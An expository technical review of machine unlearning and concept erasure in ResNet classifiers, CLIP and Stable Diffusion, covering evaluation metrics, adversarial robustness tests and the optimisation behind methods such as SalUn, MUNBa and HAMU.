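# Evaluating Machine Unlearning in ResNet, CLIP and Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

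## Machine unlearning, the three kinds of model and how forgetting is scored

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data, or of something learned from them, from a trained model while keeping the rest of the model's ability. It grew out of data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Canada's PIPEDA and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to delete their personal data, but deleting a photograph from a server does not change a face-recognition model already trained on it. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) interpret the right to deletion as covering the model too. They add two reasons for unlearning that have little to do with privacy. Outdated records make a model worse, and a company that finds poisoned examples in its training data will want to remove their effect.

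There are additional reasons to use unlearning on image generators. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose developers published its code and weights in 2022, can imitate living artists and produce pornography. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) mentions a copyright lawsuit against its makers and points out that users could easily switch off the first version's safety filter because they had the code. A model that could not produce the unwanted images would not need a filter. Researchers usually call unlearning in image generators concept erasure.

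### The retrained reference and the forget set

The surest way to remove data is to train a new model without them. Write $D$ for the full training set, $D_f$ for the forget set (the data to go) and $D_r$ for the retain set (everything else). If $A$ is the training procedure, the original model is $M = A(D)$, and an unlearning method $U$ succeeds, in the definition that Wang and colleagues give, when

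$$U(M, D, D_f) \simeq A(D_r).$$

The model on the right is the retrained reference. It was never trained on the forget set, so it shows how a model behaves on those data without their influence.

The sign in the middle means "about the same as" because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data end in different weights and slightly different behaviour. Evaluators therefore mostly compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights, but the reference model's behaviour also varies between runs. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier ten times, and its accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. A difference smaller than that between two single runs means little.

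How well the retrained reference model classifies the forget set depends on what the set contains. The simplest case is a random sample, say 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Removing one cat picture in ten leaves enough cats for a model trained on the rest to recognise nearly all the missing ones. *MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) reports that in this case the retrained reference labelled 94.81% of the forget set correctly, about the same as its 94.26% on test images.

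Wu and Harandi also tested forgetting whole identities by removing 10% of the people in Celeb-HQ-307, a set of celebrity faces with 307 identities. The retrained reference scored 0.00% on the forget set because no remaining training image was labelled with those people's names. The same reasoning applies to removing a whole class. A forget accuracy near zero is therefore the right result when the forget set is a class or a person. It would be badly wrong for a random sample, because it would mean that the method had damaged the model on images it should treat like any other unfamiliar picture. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* that the goal is to come close to the retrained reference, and that a higher forgetting score is not necessarily better.

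This definition cannot be applied to a concept, such as nudity or a painter's style. Gandikota and colleagues observe that a generator may have learned the concept from a "large and unknown subset" of its training images, so nobody can specify $D_f$, which the right-hand side of the definition requires. The aim also changes from a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data to a generator that no longer depicts a certain thing.

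### ResNet, CLIP and Stable Diffusion

A ResNet, or residual network, is an image classifier whose many layers are grouped into blocks, each of which adds its output to its own input. The layers turn an image $x$ into a vector of features $h(x)$, and a final linear layer turns the features into a score for each class, $Wh(x) + b$. The label is the class with the highest score. An unlearning method can therefore make the label wrong by changing only $W$, leaving the features $h(x)$ unchanged.

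Small ResNets are also the only models here for which the reference is quick to produce. Fan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, a version with 18 layers, on 90% of CIFAR-10 in about 43 minutes. The unlearning methods they compared with it took between eight seconds and a little over three minutes. These methods save only about 40 minutes, and the reason to experiment at this scale is that researchers can compare the results with a retrained model.

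CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no final layer with a slot for each class. It consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ that map pictures and phrases to vectors in one shared space. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with captions, using an objective that pulls the vector of each image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the others. The result can classify images it had no specific training for. The user writes a phrase $t_c$ for every class $c$, such as "a photo of a beagle", and takes the class whose phrase lies closest to the image:

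$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big).$$

Accuracy on this task is called zero-shot accuracy. The user sets the classes by typing phrases, so forgetting one class in CLIP means disrupting the match between some images and some phrases in encoders that also handle an open-ended number of other phrases. Many larger systems depend on those encoders, including image search and captioning programs and Stable Diffusion, which processes prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

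OpenAI has kept the original CLIP's 400 million training pairs private, so researchers cannot retrain it without some of them to get a reference model. The one well-built reference comes from *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026), which trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million public pairs. The "compromised" model also received about 60,000 pairs that link the synthetic faces of 774 invented people to private details such as phone numbers and blood types. The clean model never received those pairs and serves as the reference. Training took about 65 hours on 128 H100 processors, and the clean model reaches 63% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (a photo collection with 1,000 classes), against 64% for OpenAI's model of the same design.

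The set-up also separates two meanings of forgetting an "identity": removing everything about a person, and removing one association, such as their phone number, while keeping another, such as their job. It cannot provide a reference for what the original CLIP learned from the web. Selvas-Sala and colleagues know what the clean model lacks because they added that information to the other model themselves.

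Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It generates images in a smaller "latent" space defined by an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder that compresses images with a decoder that restores them. Generation starts from pure random noise $z_T$ in this space. At each of several dozen steps, a large network called the U-Net predicts the noise still present in the current state $z_t$, and the program subtracts part of it. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into a picture. The prompt guides this process through a text encoder, which converts it into a condition $c$ that the U-Net uses in its prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$.

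The dependence on the prompt would be rather weak without a further device, classifier-free guidance. At every step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big).$$

The guidance scale $\alpha$ is greater than 1; Fan and colleagues use 7.5. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and it is an obvious place to intervene for anyone who wants a certain prompt to push somewhere else. Inside the U-Net the words take effect through the cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that these layers respond to the presence of a word in the prompt, whereas the other layers contribute to an object's appearance whether or not the prompt names it. A method that edits only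 the cross-attention may therefore cut the link from the word "nude" and leave the ability to draw nudity in place. (Concept erasure has since spread to generators that use a related technique, flow matching, the subject of *FlowErase-RL* (2026).)

Routine retraining is hardly practical at this scale. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the main training set as 2.32 billion pairs of images and English texts taken from the web. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the nearest thing to a retrained reference for nudity, since its developers filtered explicit images out of its training data. Training it took 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports erasing a concept from version 1.5 in under 15 seconds on a single graphics card. Gandikota and colleagues ran version 2.0 on a set of 4,703 risky prompts and still counted 417 images with exposed body parts,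 against 796 from version 1.4. The filter may have let images through, or the model may have put the concept together from permitted ones, and the count doesn't show which.

Fan and colleagues left the retrained reference model out of their Stable Diffusion experiments because it would have taken too much compute. But they retrained a much smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with the airplane images removed. When prompted for an airplane, this model generated something unrelated, and its cars and horses were as good as before. This result gives some idea of how an image generator should behave after unlearning.

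### Three demands and the scores for them

Wu and Harandi claim that their method improves forgetting precision, generalisation and adversarial robustness, which are separate requirements for any unlearned model. Forgetting precision means removing the target completely and little else with it. Generalisation means performing as well as before on unseen data and on tasks or concepts that were not meant to change. Adversarial robustness means that the target stays forgotten even when someone searches for an input that brings it back. These requirements can conflict, because changing the weights drastically enough to keep a concept out under attack is liable to damage related concepts (over-erasure), while the target may still be recoverable after a change small enough to spare them.

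The basic scores for a classifier are its accuracy on the forget set, on the retain set and on test images not used in training. When the model must forget a whole class, Jia and colleagues also remove that class's images from the test set. Many papers replace forget-set accuracy with unlearning accuracy, which is 100% minus forget-set accuracy.

Accuracy cannot show whether a model still treats the forget set as familiar, and for that evaluators use membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a typical version. The tester trains a small classifier on the model's confidence in its answers, with images from the retain set as examples of members and test images as examples of non-members. Then the tester runs it on the forget set and records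 the share that it takes for non-members:

$$\text{MIA} = \frac{TN}{|D_f|},$$

where $TN$ is the number of forget-set images judged never to have been in the training data. One might expect a retrained reference to score 100%. On the Celeb-HQ identities it does, but for random CIFAR-10 samples Wu and Harandi's reference scored only 13.05%, because the model was about as confident on unseen pictures of familiar classes as on the ones it had trained on. So here too the number to aim for is the reference's own, though *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) reports that adding or removing a few samples can move some versions of the score almost anywhere.

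Fan and colleagues introduced the average gap to combine the four numbers. With an asterisk for the retrained reference, and subscripts for the forget, retain and test data,

$$\text{Average gap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\text{Acc}_f - \text{Acc}_f^*| + |\text{Acc}_r - \text{Acc}_r^*| + |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_t^*| + |\text{MIA} - \text{MIA}^*|\Big).$$

One CIFAR-10 experiment, with 10% of the data to forget, included two simple methods. Fine-tuning trains the original model a little longer on the retain set, in the hope that it will forget the rest. Random labelling trains the original model on the forget set with wrong labels.

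| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Fan and colleagues) | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | MIA | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 |
| Random labelling | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 |

Fine-tuning has forgotten too little, because the membership test classifies fewer forget-set images as non-members than it should. Random labelling makes the forget set look much less familiar than images the model has never seen, which could itself reveal that someone asked for their removal. The average gap uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a method forgot too little or too much. It also reduces fine-tuning's ten-point miss on membership to 3.78 by including two near-zero accuracy gaps. The average is convenient for ranking methods on small classifiers, but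 it is better to read the four columns first. It also needs a retrained reference, so nobody can compute it for the original CLIP or for Stable Diffusion.

For image generators, unlearning accuracy is the share of images, generated from prompts that name the target, in which a separate classifier does not recognise the target. Researchers usually test object unlearning on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as church, parachute and golf ball. They erase one class, prompt the generator for "an image of" it, and label the results with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The score does not measure image quality, so a generator that produced only grey noise would have perfect unlearning accuracy.

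The standard prompts for testing nudity erasure are the 4,703 I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) mentioned above. Schramowski and colleagues collected them from real users' prompts. They also cover violence and other offensive content, which is one reason most of them produce no nudity even in the unedited model. A detector called NudeNet counts the exposed body parts in the images. The count depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which Wu and Harandi set at 0.6 and *Bi-Erasing* (2025) sets at 0.5, so their totals are not directly comparable. To score the erasure of celebrities, *Bi-Erasing* uses a program that finds the face in the picture and identifies the most likely match.

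What the generator keeps shows up in two further scores, usually on COCO-30K, a set of 30,000 captions of everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection. The first is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image-recognition network (Inception) turns every picture in two sets, for example real photographs and generated images, into a feature vector, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two clouds of vectors:

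$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID compares whole sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. It does not check whether each image matches its prompt, so a model could score well with good-looking images of the wrong things. The CLIP score measures this match as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt, commonly multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

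In Wu and Harandi's tests on COCO-30K, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 15.97 and a CLIP score of 31.32, which are the baselines for judging an erased model. Neither score is reliably comparable across set-ups. The three erasure methods that Fan and colleagues tested on Imagenette have average FIDs between 1.2 and 1.5, but those FIDs were calculated against different comparison images, so the lower values are not evidence of better pictures.

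Ordinary prompts leave robustness untested. Its measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts after which the erased concept appears. Wu and Harandi compute it on 142 prompts related to nudity, all of which succeed against the unedited model, so each prompt is worth 0.7 of a percentage point. The rate means little without the name of the test behind it, because the tests in use grant the tester very different access:

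- Ring-A-Bell, which Hsu, Tsai and Xie (2023) present in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, assumes no knowledge of the target model and varies the prompt as a whole.
- UnlearnDiffAtk, the test that Wu and Harandi use, assumes access to the unlearned model itself and varies a few tokens (words or fragments of words) of an existing prompt.
- Textual inversion, one of the probes that *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) applies to ten objects and three styles, assumes access to the model and to pictures of the erased concept, and varies the vector that stands for an invented word.

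A success with Ring-A-Bell suggests a risk even for a service that keeps its model hidden. A success with textual inversion shows that the weights can still render the concept, though the pictures the tester supplied may explain part of the result. It is better evidence of the knowledge left in the model than of what an ordinary user could produce by typing a prompt.

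## First view: forgetting and usefulness can be balanced by better optimisation

When a method unlearns by changing weights in small steps, each step should make the model forget a little more while keeping it as good as before at everything else. On the first view of the experiments, a method can do both, and the methods that forget too little or damage the model fail because they combine the two aims badly. Wu and Harandi make this case most fully, arguing that researchers had paid little attention to how the two aims interact during optimisation. They blame the failures on gradient conflict and gradient dominance.

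Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_r$ for the ordinary training loss on the retain set and $\mathcal{L}_f$ for a forgetting loss. Papers differ over the sign of the second. Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ always falls as the model forgets, so the aim is to lower both losses. Their gradients $g_r$ and $g_f$ point in the direction of steepest increase, and each step therefore subtracts some combination of them:

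$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g, \qquad \tilde g = \alpha_r g_r + \alpha_f g_f.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and most methods fix the coefficients $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_f$ in advance. A small step changes $\mathcal{L}_r$ by about $-\eta\, g_r^\top \tilde g$ and $\mathcal{L}_f$ by about $-\eta\, g_f^\top \tilde g$, so each loss decreases when its inner product is positive.

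The gradients conflict when $g_r^\top g_f < 0$, meaning the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. A gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other. One gradient dominates when $\alpha_r\|g_r\|$ and $\alpha_f\|g_f\|$ are very unequal, because the weighted sum then points almost entirely in the direction of the longer one. Wu and Harandi often observed both conflict and dominance while training a classifier to forget a random sample of CIFAR-10, with coefficients of 1 for preservation and 0.1 for forgetting. Raising the forgetting coefficient to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 did not remove the problem.

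### Fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random labels

The simplest methods avoid balancing the two losses by using only one. Fine-tuning lowers only $\mathcal{L}_r$. Jia and colleagues justify this by catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old abilities while it trains on something else. But the model has already trained on the retain set and fits it almost perfectly, so $g_r$ starts close to zero and barely changes the weights.

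The small push that remains may go the wrong way. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out what one step of fine-tuning on a retained example $z_r$ does to the ordinary training loss $\ell$ of a forget-set example $z_f$:

$$\Delta \ell(z_f) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z_f)^\top \nabla \ell(z_r).$$

If the two examples are both pictures of cats, their gradients tend to point the same way, so training on one tends to improve the model's performance on the other. This fits the result in the table above, where the fine-tuned classifier had forgotten too little.

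Gradient ascent instead ignores the retain set and sets $\mathcal{L}_f = -\ell(D_f)$, the negative of the training loss on the forget set. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, because a model can always become more confidently wrong. $\mathcal{L}_f$ therefore has no minimum, and the outcome depends on when the user stops. In one of Wu and Harandi's tests, a face classifier had to forget half of its 307 identities. Gradient ascent reduced its test accuracy to 60.39%, against 88.09% for the retrained reference, and the classifier still recognised 74.00% of the pictures it should have forgotten. Gradient ascent's results are averages over runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 and 18 percentage points.

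With random labelling, $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the cross-entropy on wrongly labelled images from the forget set, so it cannot fall below zero. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *Scissorhands*, an earlier method of theirs, object that this is still training on the forget set. They cite evidence that networks can learn the true distribution of data with random labels, and suspect that the model memorises the images it was supposed to forget. The loss only trains the model to predict different labels and does not directly require its features to change, so a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on those features) is needed to tell whether they did.

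These methods fail more visibly on image generators. Fan and colleagues tried to use them to make the small CIFAR-10 diffusion model forget airplanes. Gradient ascent and random labelling also degraded its pictures of cars, birds and horses, while the fine-tuned model still generated airplanes.

### Changing only some of the weights

One way to limit the damage is to limit the number of weights that matter. Jia and colleagues came to this through pruning, the practice of setting many of a network's weights to zero to make it smaller. They extended an earlier bound on how far gradient ascent, applied to a single training example, leaves the weights from those of a retrained model. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for each surviving weight and 0 for each pruned one, the bound is

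$$e(m) = O\big(\eta^2\, t\, \|m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\|_2\, \sigma(m)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is how far training moved the weights from their starting values, and $\sigma(m)$ measures the sharpest curvature of the loss among the surviving weights. Pruning shrinks the last two factors, which lowers the bound. When Jia and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 before unlearning, fine-tuning became much better at forgetting a class once more than 90% of the weights were removed. At 99%, the model began to lose accuracy on the classes it should have kept.

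Their own method, $\ell_1$-sparse, doesn't need a pruned model to start with. It is fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) + \gamma \|\theta\|_1.$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. Weights that are important for the retain set can stay large, since shrinking them would raise $\mathcal{L}_r$, while weights that served only the forget set should decay. The theoretical support is rather indirect, because the bound applies to gradient ascent on one example and a smaller upper bound need not mean a smaller error. The method is also sensitive to the amount of data to be forgotten. In Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, its average gap was 2.26 for forgetting a tenth of the data and 5.72 for forgetting half.

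Fan and colleagues' method, SalUn (saliency unlearning), keeps the weights dense and chooses which of them may move. It computes the gradient of the forget set's training loss once, at the original weights $\theta_o$, and marks the weights where it is large:

$$m_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \big|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_o; D_f)\big|_i \ge \gamma, \qquad m_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

SalUn usually sets the threshold $\gamma$ at the median, so half the weights stay frozen. It trains the other half with random labels on the forget set and correct labels on the retain set, adding the two losses with a fixed weight. Stable Diffusion has no labels to randomise, so SalUn trains the U-Net to predict the same noise for the unwanted prompt $c$ as for some other prompt $c'$, and adds the ordinary diffusion loss on images that should be retained.

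The choice of which weights to freeze affects the results. When Fan and colleagues froze a random half of the weights in their CIFAR-10 diffusion model, an airplane prompt could produce plain noise, and images of several other classes got worse. Using a gradient-based mask to choose the weights avoided both problems.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later offered an explanation of why masking helps. Suppose that for one weight the forgetting gradient is 0.50 and the preservation gradient is −0.48. The sum is 0.02, and a step against it lowers $\mathcal{L}_f$ a little and raises $\mathcal{L}_r$ a little. Bai and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, moving any weight whose two gradients are sizeable but nearly cancel improves one loss and worsens the other. Masking avoids this trade-off by freezing such weights.

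This result does not carry over directly to SalUn, for two reasons. First, the proof concerns the combined gradient, whereas SalUn builds its mask only from the forget set's gradient in the original model. It can therefore update a weight like the one in the example, because 0.50 is large, and freeze one where both gradients agree. Second, the proof establishes the direction of the harm but not its size, and plain gradient descent hardly moves a weight whose combined gradient is 0.02. Bai and colleagues' variant follows the theory more closely. It breaks each layer's combined gradient into its singular components (independent directions ranked by strength) and by default drops the weakest 30%. Adding it to SalUn cut the average gap from 1.21 to 1.10 when the task was to forget a tenth of CIFAR-10, and from 7.40 to 5.35 on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. The first gain is small, though it appeared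 with all five random seeds.

Scissorhands is more drastic than SalUn. For each weight, Wu and Harandi multiply the gradient of the loss on the forget set by the weight's value, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They replace the highest-scoring weights with random values. This removes much of what the model learned about the forget set, but also some of what it learned from other data, so a second stage has to repair the model.

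The repair stage lowers $\mathcal{L}_r + \lambda \mathcal{L}_f$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the negated training loss of gradient ascent and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Because the retain set may resemble the forget set, repairing the one could teach the model the other again. Scissorhands therefore checks each combined gradient $g_o$ before using it. If $g_o^\top g_f$ is negative, the step would undo some forgetting, and the method removes the offending part:

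$$g = g_o - \frac{g_o^\top g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f.$$

The corrected step is at right angles to $g_f$, so to first order it leaves $\mathcal{L}_f$ unchanged. This removes the conflict but makes no progress on forgetting, and the preservation gradient can still supply most of the step's length. Wu and Harandi designed MUNBa to address this dominance as well.

### MUNBa: the update as a bargain

MUNBa (Machine Unlearning via Nash Bargaining), which appeared at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, borrows from John Nash's theory of how two parties should divide the gains from cooperation. Nash's solution is to maximise the product of their gains, and it stays the same if one party measures its gain in different units. This makes it attractive for unlearning, because neither forgetting nor usefulness gets more weight just for having a longer gradient.

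Wu and Harandi treat forgetting and preservation as the two players. Each player's utility is the rate at which the joint update lowers its loss:

$$u_r(\tilde g) = g_r^\top \tilde g, \qquad u_f(\tilde g) = g_f^\top \tilde g.$$

If the players fail to agree, the model stays where it is and both get zero. Maximising the product of the utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so the problem at each step is

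$$\max_{\|\tilde g\| \le \epsilon} \; \log(g_r^\top \tilde g) + \log(g_f^\top \tilde g).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as a utility approaches zero, which rules out any update that benefits one player by driving the other's utility to zero. It also gives less weight to a gain for a player whose utility is already high.

To solve the problem, note that a longer update in the same direction raises both utilities, so the best one lies on the edge of the ball. There the gradient of the objective must be parallel to $\tilde g$:

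$$\frac{1}{u_r(\tilde g)}\,g_r + \frac{1}{u_f(\tilde g)}\,g_f = \lambda \tilde g.$$

Only the direction matters at this point, because the learning rate will set the size of the step, so Wu and Harandi choose the scale that makes $\lambda = 1$. The equation then has the form $\tilde g = \alpha_r g_r + \alpha_f g_f$, with $\alpha_r = 1/u_r(\tilde g)$ and $\alpha_f = 1/u_f(\tilde g)$. Taking the inner product of $\tilde g$ with each gradient in turn gives two equations for the two coefficients:

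$$\alpha_r\|g_r\|^2 + \alpha_f\, g_r^\top g_f = \frac{1}{\alpha_r}, \qquad \alpha_r\, g_r^\top g_f + \alpha_f\|g_f\|^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha_f}.$$

In matrix form this is $K\alpha = 1/\alpha$, where $K$ holds the inner products of the gradients and the division is element by element. Earlier work on training one network for many tasks had to approximate the solution. With two players there is an exact one. If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients,

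$$\alpha_r = \frac{1}{\|g_r\|}\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\phi}{\sin^2\phi + \xi}}, \qquad \alpha_f = \frac{1}{\|g_f\|}\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\phi}{\sin^2\phi + \xi}}.$$

The small constant $\xi$ only prevents division by zero. (Anyone implementing the method should beware of Wu and Harandi's supplement in the conference proceedings, which prints a different formula for $\alpha_f$ that does not satisfy $K\alpha = 1/\alpha$.)

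The formula is simpler than it looks. Set $\xi$ to zero and use $\sin^2\phi = (1-\cos\phi)(1+\cos\phi)$. The square root becomes $1/\sqrt{1+\cos\phi}$, and

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos\phi}}\left(\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}\right).$$

MUNBa therefore scales both gradients to length one and adds them, and the result bisects the angle between them. The sum in brackets has squared length $2 + 2\cos\phi$, which gives $\tilde g$ a squared length of 2, so the update has length $\sqrt 2$ whatever the gradients are.

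A two-dimensional example shows what the rule changes. Let $g_r = (4, 0)$ and $g_f = (-0.5, 0.866)$. The preservation gradient is four times as long as the forgetting gradient, and the angle between them is 120 degrees, so there is both dominance and conflict. Since $\cos\phi = -0.5$, the common factor is $1/\sqrt{0.5} = 1.414$. This gives $\alpha_r = 0.354$ and $\alpha_f = 1.414$, and the update is

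$$\tilde g = 0.354\,(4, 0) + 1.414\,(-0.5, 0.866) = (0.707, 1.225).$$

Both utilities are positive, 2.83 for preservation and 0.707 for forgetting. The weighted sum with coefficients 1 and 0.1 is about $(3.95, 0.087)$, which gives a forgetting utility of −1.90, so a step meant to improve both preservation and forgetting makes the model remember the forget set better.

The three updates have different lengths, so the table below also gives each update's progress on each loss as a share of the most progress possible with a step of the same length.

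| Rule | Update | Utilities (preservation, forgetting) | Share of fastest preservation | Share of fastest forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 1 and 0.1 | (3.95, 0.087) | 15.8, −1.90 | 1.00 | −0.48 |
| The same sum after Scissorhands' correction | (3.00, 1.73) | 12.0, 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| MUNBa | (0.707, 1.225) | 2.83, 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MUNBa balances the two players in the sense that it always gives them equal shares, $\cos(\phi/2)$ each. The two losses can still fall at different speeds. In the example, the preservation loss falls four times as fast because its gradient is four times as long.

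A weighted sum could also have worked here. With $\alpha_r = 1$, any forgetting coefficient between 2 and 8 gives both players a positive utility, and MUNBa's choice corresponds to 4. But this range shifts as the gradients change in length and angle at every step, so a fixed coefficient that suits the first hundred steps may be useless for the next hundred. MUNBa recomputes the coefficient at each step, which requires two separate gradients and three inner products. On CIFAR-10 it took 3.19 minutes, about the same as SalUn's 3.05.

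Wu and Harandi support MUNBa partly with histograms showing that its update is positively aligned with both gradients and that the ratio of the gradients' weighted lengths is 1.0. These histograms confirm only the algebra, because any update that bisects the angle between two normalised gradients has those properties, whether or not the model forgets well. Evidence for the view therefore has to come from how the unlearned models perform.

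### What the guarantee covers

Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step improves both losses. This is the mathematical basis for the optimism of the first view, since in a network with millions of weights exact opposition would be a freak event. Wu and Harandi turn it into a guarantee that neither loss ever rises. It rests on smoothness: moving the weights by some distance must change each gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. Because the update has length $\sqrt 2$, each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ then obeys

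$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta - \eta \tilde g) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{\alpha_i} + \beta\eta^2,$$

and neither loss can rise if $\eta$ is at most $1/(\beta\alpha_i)$ for both players.

The condition on $\eta$ is strict. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, the coefficients grow without limit and the permitted step shrinks to zero, but MUNBa's update keeps the same length. At 170 degrees each player gets only 9% of its fastest progress, and the step is nearly perpendicular to both gradients, where curvature may raise both losses. A user who wanted the guarantee would have to know $\beta$ and adjust the learning rate at every step. Wu and Harandi set learning rates in the ordinary way in their experiments. For Stable Diffusion they also use the optimiser Adam, which rescales every weight's gradient separately, so the weights don't move along $\tilde g$. The theorem also doesn't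 cover ResNets, because their activation functions have kinks where the loss isn't smooth.

Both gradients also come from small batches of images. When a model already fits its retain set, $g_r$ is tiny, and much of it may be sampling noise. MUNBa scales it up to the same length as $g_f$. Wu and Harandi warn that very small batches can destabilise the method.

They further claim that the process converges to a Pareto stationary point, one from which no small step lowers both losses to first order. Formally, there are weights $\lambda_r, \lambda_f \ge 0$ that sum to one and satisfy

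$$\lambda_r g_r + \lambda_f g_f = 0.$$

The proof is wrong that $\tilde g$ shrinks to zero, since $\tilde g$ has fixed length. The step size $\eta$ shrinks instead. The conclusion still holds if the largest permitted $\eta$ is halved, because each step then lowers both losses by at least $\beta\eta^2$. If the losses are bounded below, $\eta$ must go to zero, which requires one gradient to vanish or the two to become opposed. The argument therefore works for forgetting with random labels but not with gradient ascent, whose negated loss has no lower bound.

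Even with the proof repaired, reaching a Pareto stationary point guarantees little about unlearning. A model with $g_r = 0$ satisfies the condition whatever it remembers (take $\lambda_r = 1$). The retrained reference is such a model, because it minimises the loss on the retain set. The original model very nearly is one too, because it fits the same data almost perfectly. A model that has minimised $\mathcal{L}_f$ and ruined everything else also satisfies the condition, since then $g_f = 0$. Wu and Harandi's scores with MUNBa are good, with an average gap of 0.97 on a tenth of CIFAR-10 against SalUn's 1.24, but Pareto stationarity does not explain them. A user might also want a different compromise from the one MUNBa reaches. A hospital that must delete patients' scans may accept a larger loss of accuracy than a photo-sorting service would, and MUNBa has no setting for that preference.

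### When a loss of usefulness is unavoidable

Chen and colleagues build the preference into the problem. Their method, HAMU (hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning), lets the user demand a minimum amount of forgetting $Q$ from each step and then looks for the step that is best for the retain set. With $R$ as the greatest permitted length of the step $\Delta\theta$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; g_r^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad -g_f^\top \Delta\theta \ge Q, \quad \|\Delta\theta\| \le R.$$

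The answer depends on a single measurable number, which Chen and colleagues call hardness. In the sign convention used here it is $\kappa = -g_r^\top g_f$, so it is large when the gradients conflict. Two thresholds divide the possibilities:

- If $\kappa \le -Q\|g_r\|/R$, the gradients agree so well that a step straight down $\mathcal{L}_r$ forgets enough by itself.
- If $\kappa$ lies above that value but no higher than $\kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2/R^2}$, HAMU mixes in just enough of the forgetting gradient to meet the demand, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ need not rise.
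- If $\kappa > \kappa_2$, every permitted step that meets the demand raises $\mathcal{L}_r$, and HAMU's stopping rule ends the process.

In the example above, $\kappa$ is 2, and $\kappa_2$ drops below 2 once the user demands more than 87% of the fastest possible forgetting. Up to that point, by a first-order estimate, forgetting does not reduce usefulness. If the user asks for exactly half of the fastest possible forgetting, HAMU's step points in the same direction as MUNBa's. MUNBa's bargain is thus one of a range of compromises that HAMU lets the user choose from.

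Chen and colleagues tested the measure on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They began with a forget set containing every image of one class, then replaced a growing share of it with images drawn from the whole training set, until it was a random sample. Estimated hardness rose with that share, with a correlation of 0.99. When the forget set was a single class, HAMU raised the training loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retain set. A plain combination of gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set did the same. With three quarters of the forget set replaced, only HAMU made more than negligible progress on one aim without hurting the other. The tests compared HAMU with five other methods, which did not include SalUn or MUNBa.

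Hardness also grew as unlearning went on, presumably because the easy gains came first. The stopping rule triggered at about the right time, though sometimes slightly after the improvement on the retain set had begun to reverse. The rule is based on the effect of the next small step, estimated from a batch of images, so it cannot predict at the outset how much usefulness the model will lose by forgetting the whole set.

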